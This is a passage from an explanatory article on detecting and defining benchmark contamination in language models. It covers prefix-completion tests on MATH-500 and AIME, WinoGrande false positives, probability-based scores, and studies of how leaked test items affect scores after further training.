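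A model's output can also match a benchmark without any leak. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence says that Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always got the easier cases, and the second replaces "easier" with "harder". A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande under the strict rule, including the two with few matches elsewhere.

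Qin and colleagues warn that the WinoGrande matches are not evidence of leakage, but they still mark those items wrong when they calculate the averages. By their figures, marking them wrong accounts for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek's model loses and slightly more than a third of the 1.3 points that Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base loses.

A result of 0% doesn't show that a corpus is clean either. The test finds only items that a model happens to generate before it reaches the output limit, and it misses any that the model has memorized imperfectly.

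### Prompting with part of an item

An older test gives the model the beginning of an item and checks whether it can supply the rest. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a general version, which samples several completions and scores each one's similarity to the true ending. This resembles the general definition of contamination by overlap, but it compares the item with the model's output instead of the training text. The evaluator still has to choose a similarity function and a threshold, and also has to decide how much of the item to reveal.

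*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how these choices affect the errors by testing seven open models on MATH-500, showing them the first 40, 60 or 80% of each problem's words. A completion counted as a match if it reproduced the ending exactly, apart from trivial differences, or had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75. Like Indel similarity, ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, but it counts words instead of characters.

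The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems that the ROUGE-L rule flagged when the models saw the first 60%.

| Words left to complete | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 31.5 | 11.8 |
| 9 to 14 | 22.8 | 9.3 |
| 15 to 24 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| 25 or more | 5.5 | 0.0 |

Short endings are easier to guess. If a model sees the first 18 of the muffin item's 23 words, only "does it sell that day?" remains. When models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, more than a third of the problems had eight words or fewer left, and these problems accounted for 49 to 73% of the flags, depending on the model.

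To measure false positives, Anand used the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams. With 60% of a problem shown, exact match flagged none of them and the ROUGE-L rule flagged 2.1%, averaged over the models. With 80% shown, the rates rose to 8.6% and 13.1%. Some models' training data could have included the 2025 exam, but with 80% shown, exact match still flagged 6.2% on the 2026 exam, which took place after all seven models were released. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left for the model to complete when 80% of the problem is shown.

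Anand had expected stock phrases to explain at least 30% of the flags on MATH-500, but they explained only 21%. Most of the easily guessed endings seem to follow from the particular problem, for example when its last words repeat a quantity defined earlier. Models from other families should guess these endings too, so Anand tried counting a match only when the ROUGE-L score was at least 0.75 and the median score of models from other families was below 0.5. With 60% of each problem shown, this reduced the share of problems flagged from 22.6% to 11.4% for the larger Qwen2.5 model and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. Like *ConStat*, the method uses other models to estimate what a clean model would do, and it adds a second threshold.

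The test can also miss contamination. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it reproduced only 2.6% in Anand's test. The fine-tuned model may have kept what it learned from the problems but lost the ability to recite them, though Anand notes that the evidence doesn't prove this.

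An exact completion doesn't prove that the corpus contained the text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), models could still complete about 40% of the tested sequences with exact matches filtered out of the training data, but only about 1% with approximate matches filtered out. The models therefore probably learned most of that 40% from near-copies. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to complete a new text word for word, using training examples that shared no n-gram with it. That text would count as contamination under an output test but not under an n-gram rule.

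Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, avoid generated text altogether. They measure how probable a model finds each item in a dataset, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. The extra item usually raises the probability if the dataset is new to the model and often lowers it if the model trained on the dataset. Their contamination score is the share of items for which it falls:

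score = (number of items whose average log-probability falls) / (number of items).

The score separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on MMLU questions, the score was also high for MMLU questions the model had not seen. Training on closely related or synthetic data can have the same effect, so a high score may mean only that the corpus contained material very similar to the benchmark.

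### Whether contamination needs an effect

People worry about contamination because it makes scores misleading, and the case for defining it by its effects starts from that concern. Almost every large corpus contains some benchmark text, and much of it changes no score. If contamination matters only because it misleads, then benchmark text that doesn't affect scores shouldn't count as contamination.

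This argument is strong for leaderboard readers, because an estimate of score inflation in points is more useful to them than a list of matching documents. The estimate also doesn't penalise a model for having seen a reading passage that the test supplies anyway, and it covers paraphrases, translations and selection by benchmark score, which verbatim rules miss. Overlap studies that report an estimated performance gain partly address the same question of how much contamination raises scores.

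One difficulty is that the effect of contamination can disappear and come back. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four small models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items among the first 2 billion. After this training, the contaminated models did about as well as clean ones trained on the same text without the copies. The researchers then trained both versions further on clean problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In almost every case, the contaminated version then scored more than 2 points higher than the clean one, and in one case 4 points higher.

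Each of these gaps is uncertain, because the 95% interval on GSM8K is almost 4 points either side for a model that solves half the items, but the pattern was consistent. Under a definition based on effects, the base model would count as clean and its fine-tuned descendant as contaminated, even though no test item entered the training data between the two. Someone who chose the base model because it counted as clean would have been misled.

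The type of later training also mattered. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. Under *ConStat*'s definition, any part of the gain that carries over to the reference benchmark doesn't count as contamination, even though it comes from leaked test items.

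The effect of a given exposure also depends on the model's size and how much data it trains on. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, with four copies of some benchmark questions. The copies raised accuracy on those questions by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. In the smaller model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the amount of data usually recommended for its size, but had no measurable effect when it trained on 15 times the recommended amount. So if contamination is defined by its effect, the same leaked file may contaminate a large model but not a small one, or a model halfway through training but not at the end.

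*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) draws on an earlier distinction between memorisation, where a model has stored an item, and exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer. A model can memorise an item without exploiting it, and a score can reveal only exploitation. Braun also points out that a detector that picks up whether the model can answer an item only restates the accuracy gap and can't explain it. Braun looked for independent evidence of familiarity in models' internal activations but found none, even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The method was too noisy to settle whether such a signal exists.

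The result also depends on the choice of reference models. If every model in the group has trained on GSM8K's test items and gained 10 points, the correction function treats those 10 points as normal, and the test flags none of them. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that relative comparisons are enough for choosing between models. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model can solve 90% of school arithmetic problems.

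A definition based on effects is least useful to a developer preparing a corpus, because there is no trained model to test yet. The developer could train small models with and without the suspect text, but the results of Bordt and colleagues suggest that the effect on a larger model could be much greater. To decide which documents to remove before training, the developer still needs a rule that compares texts.
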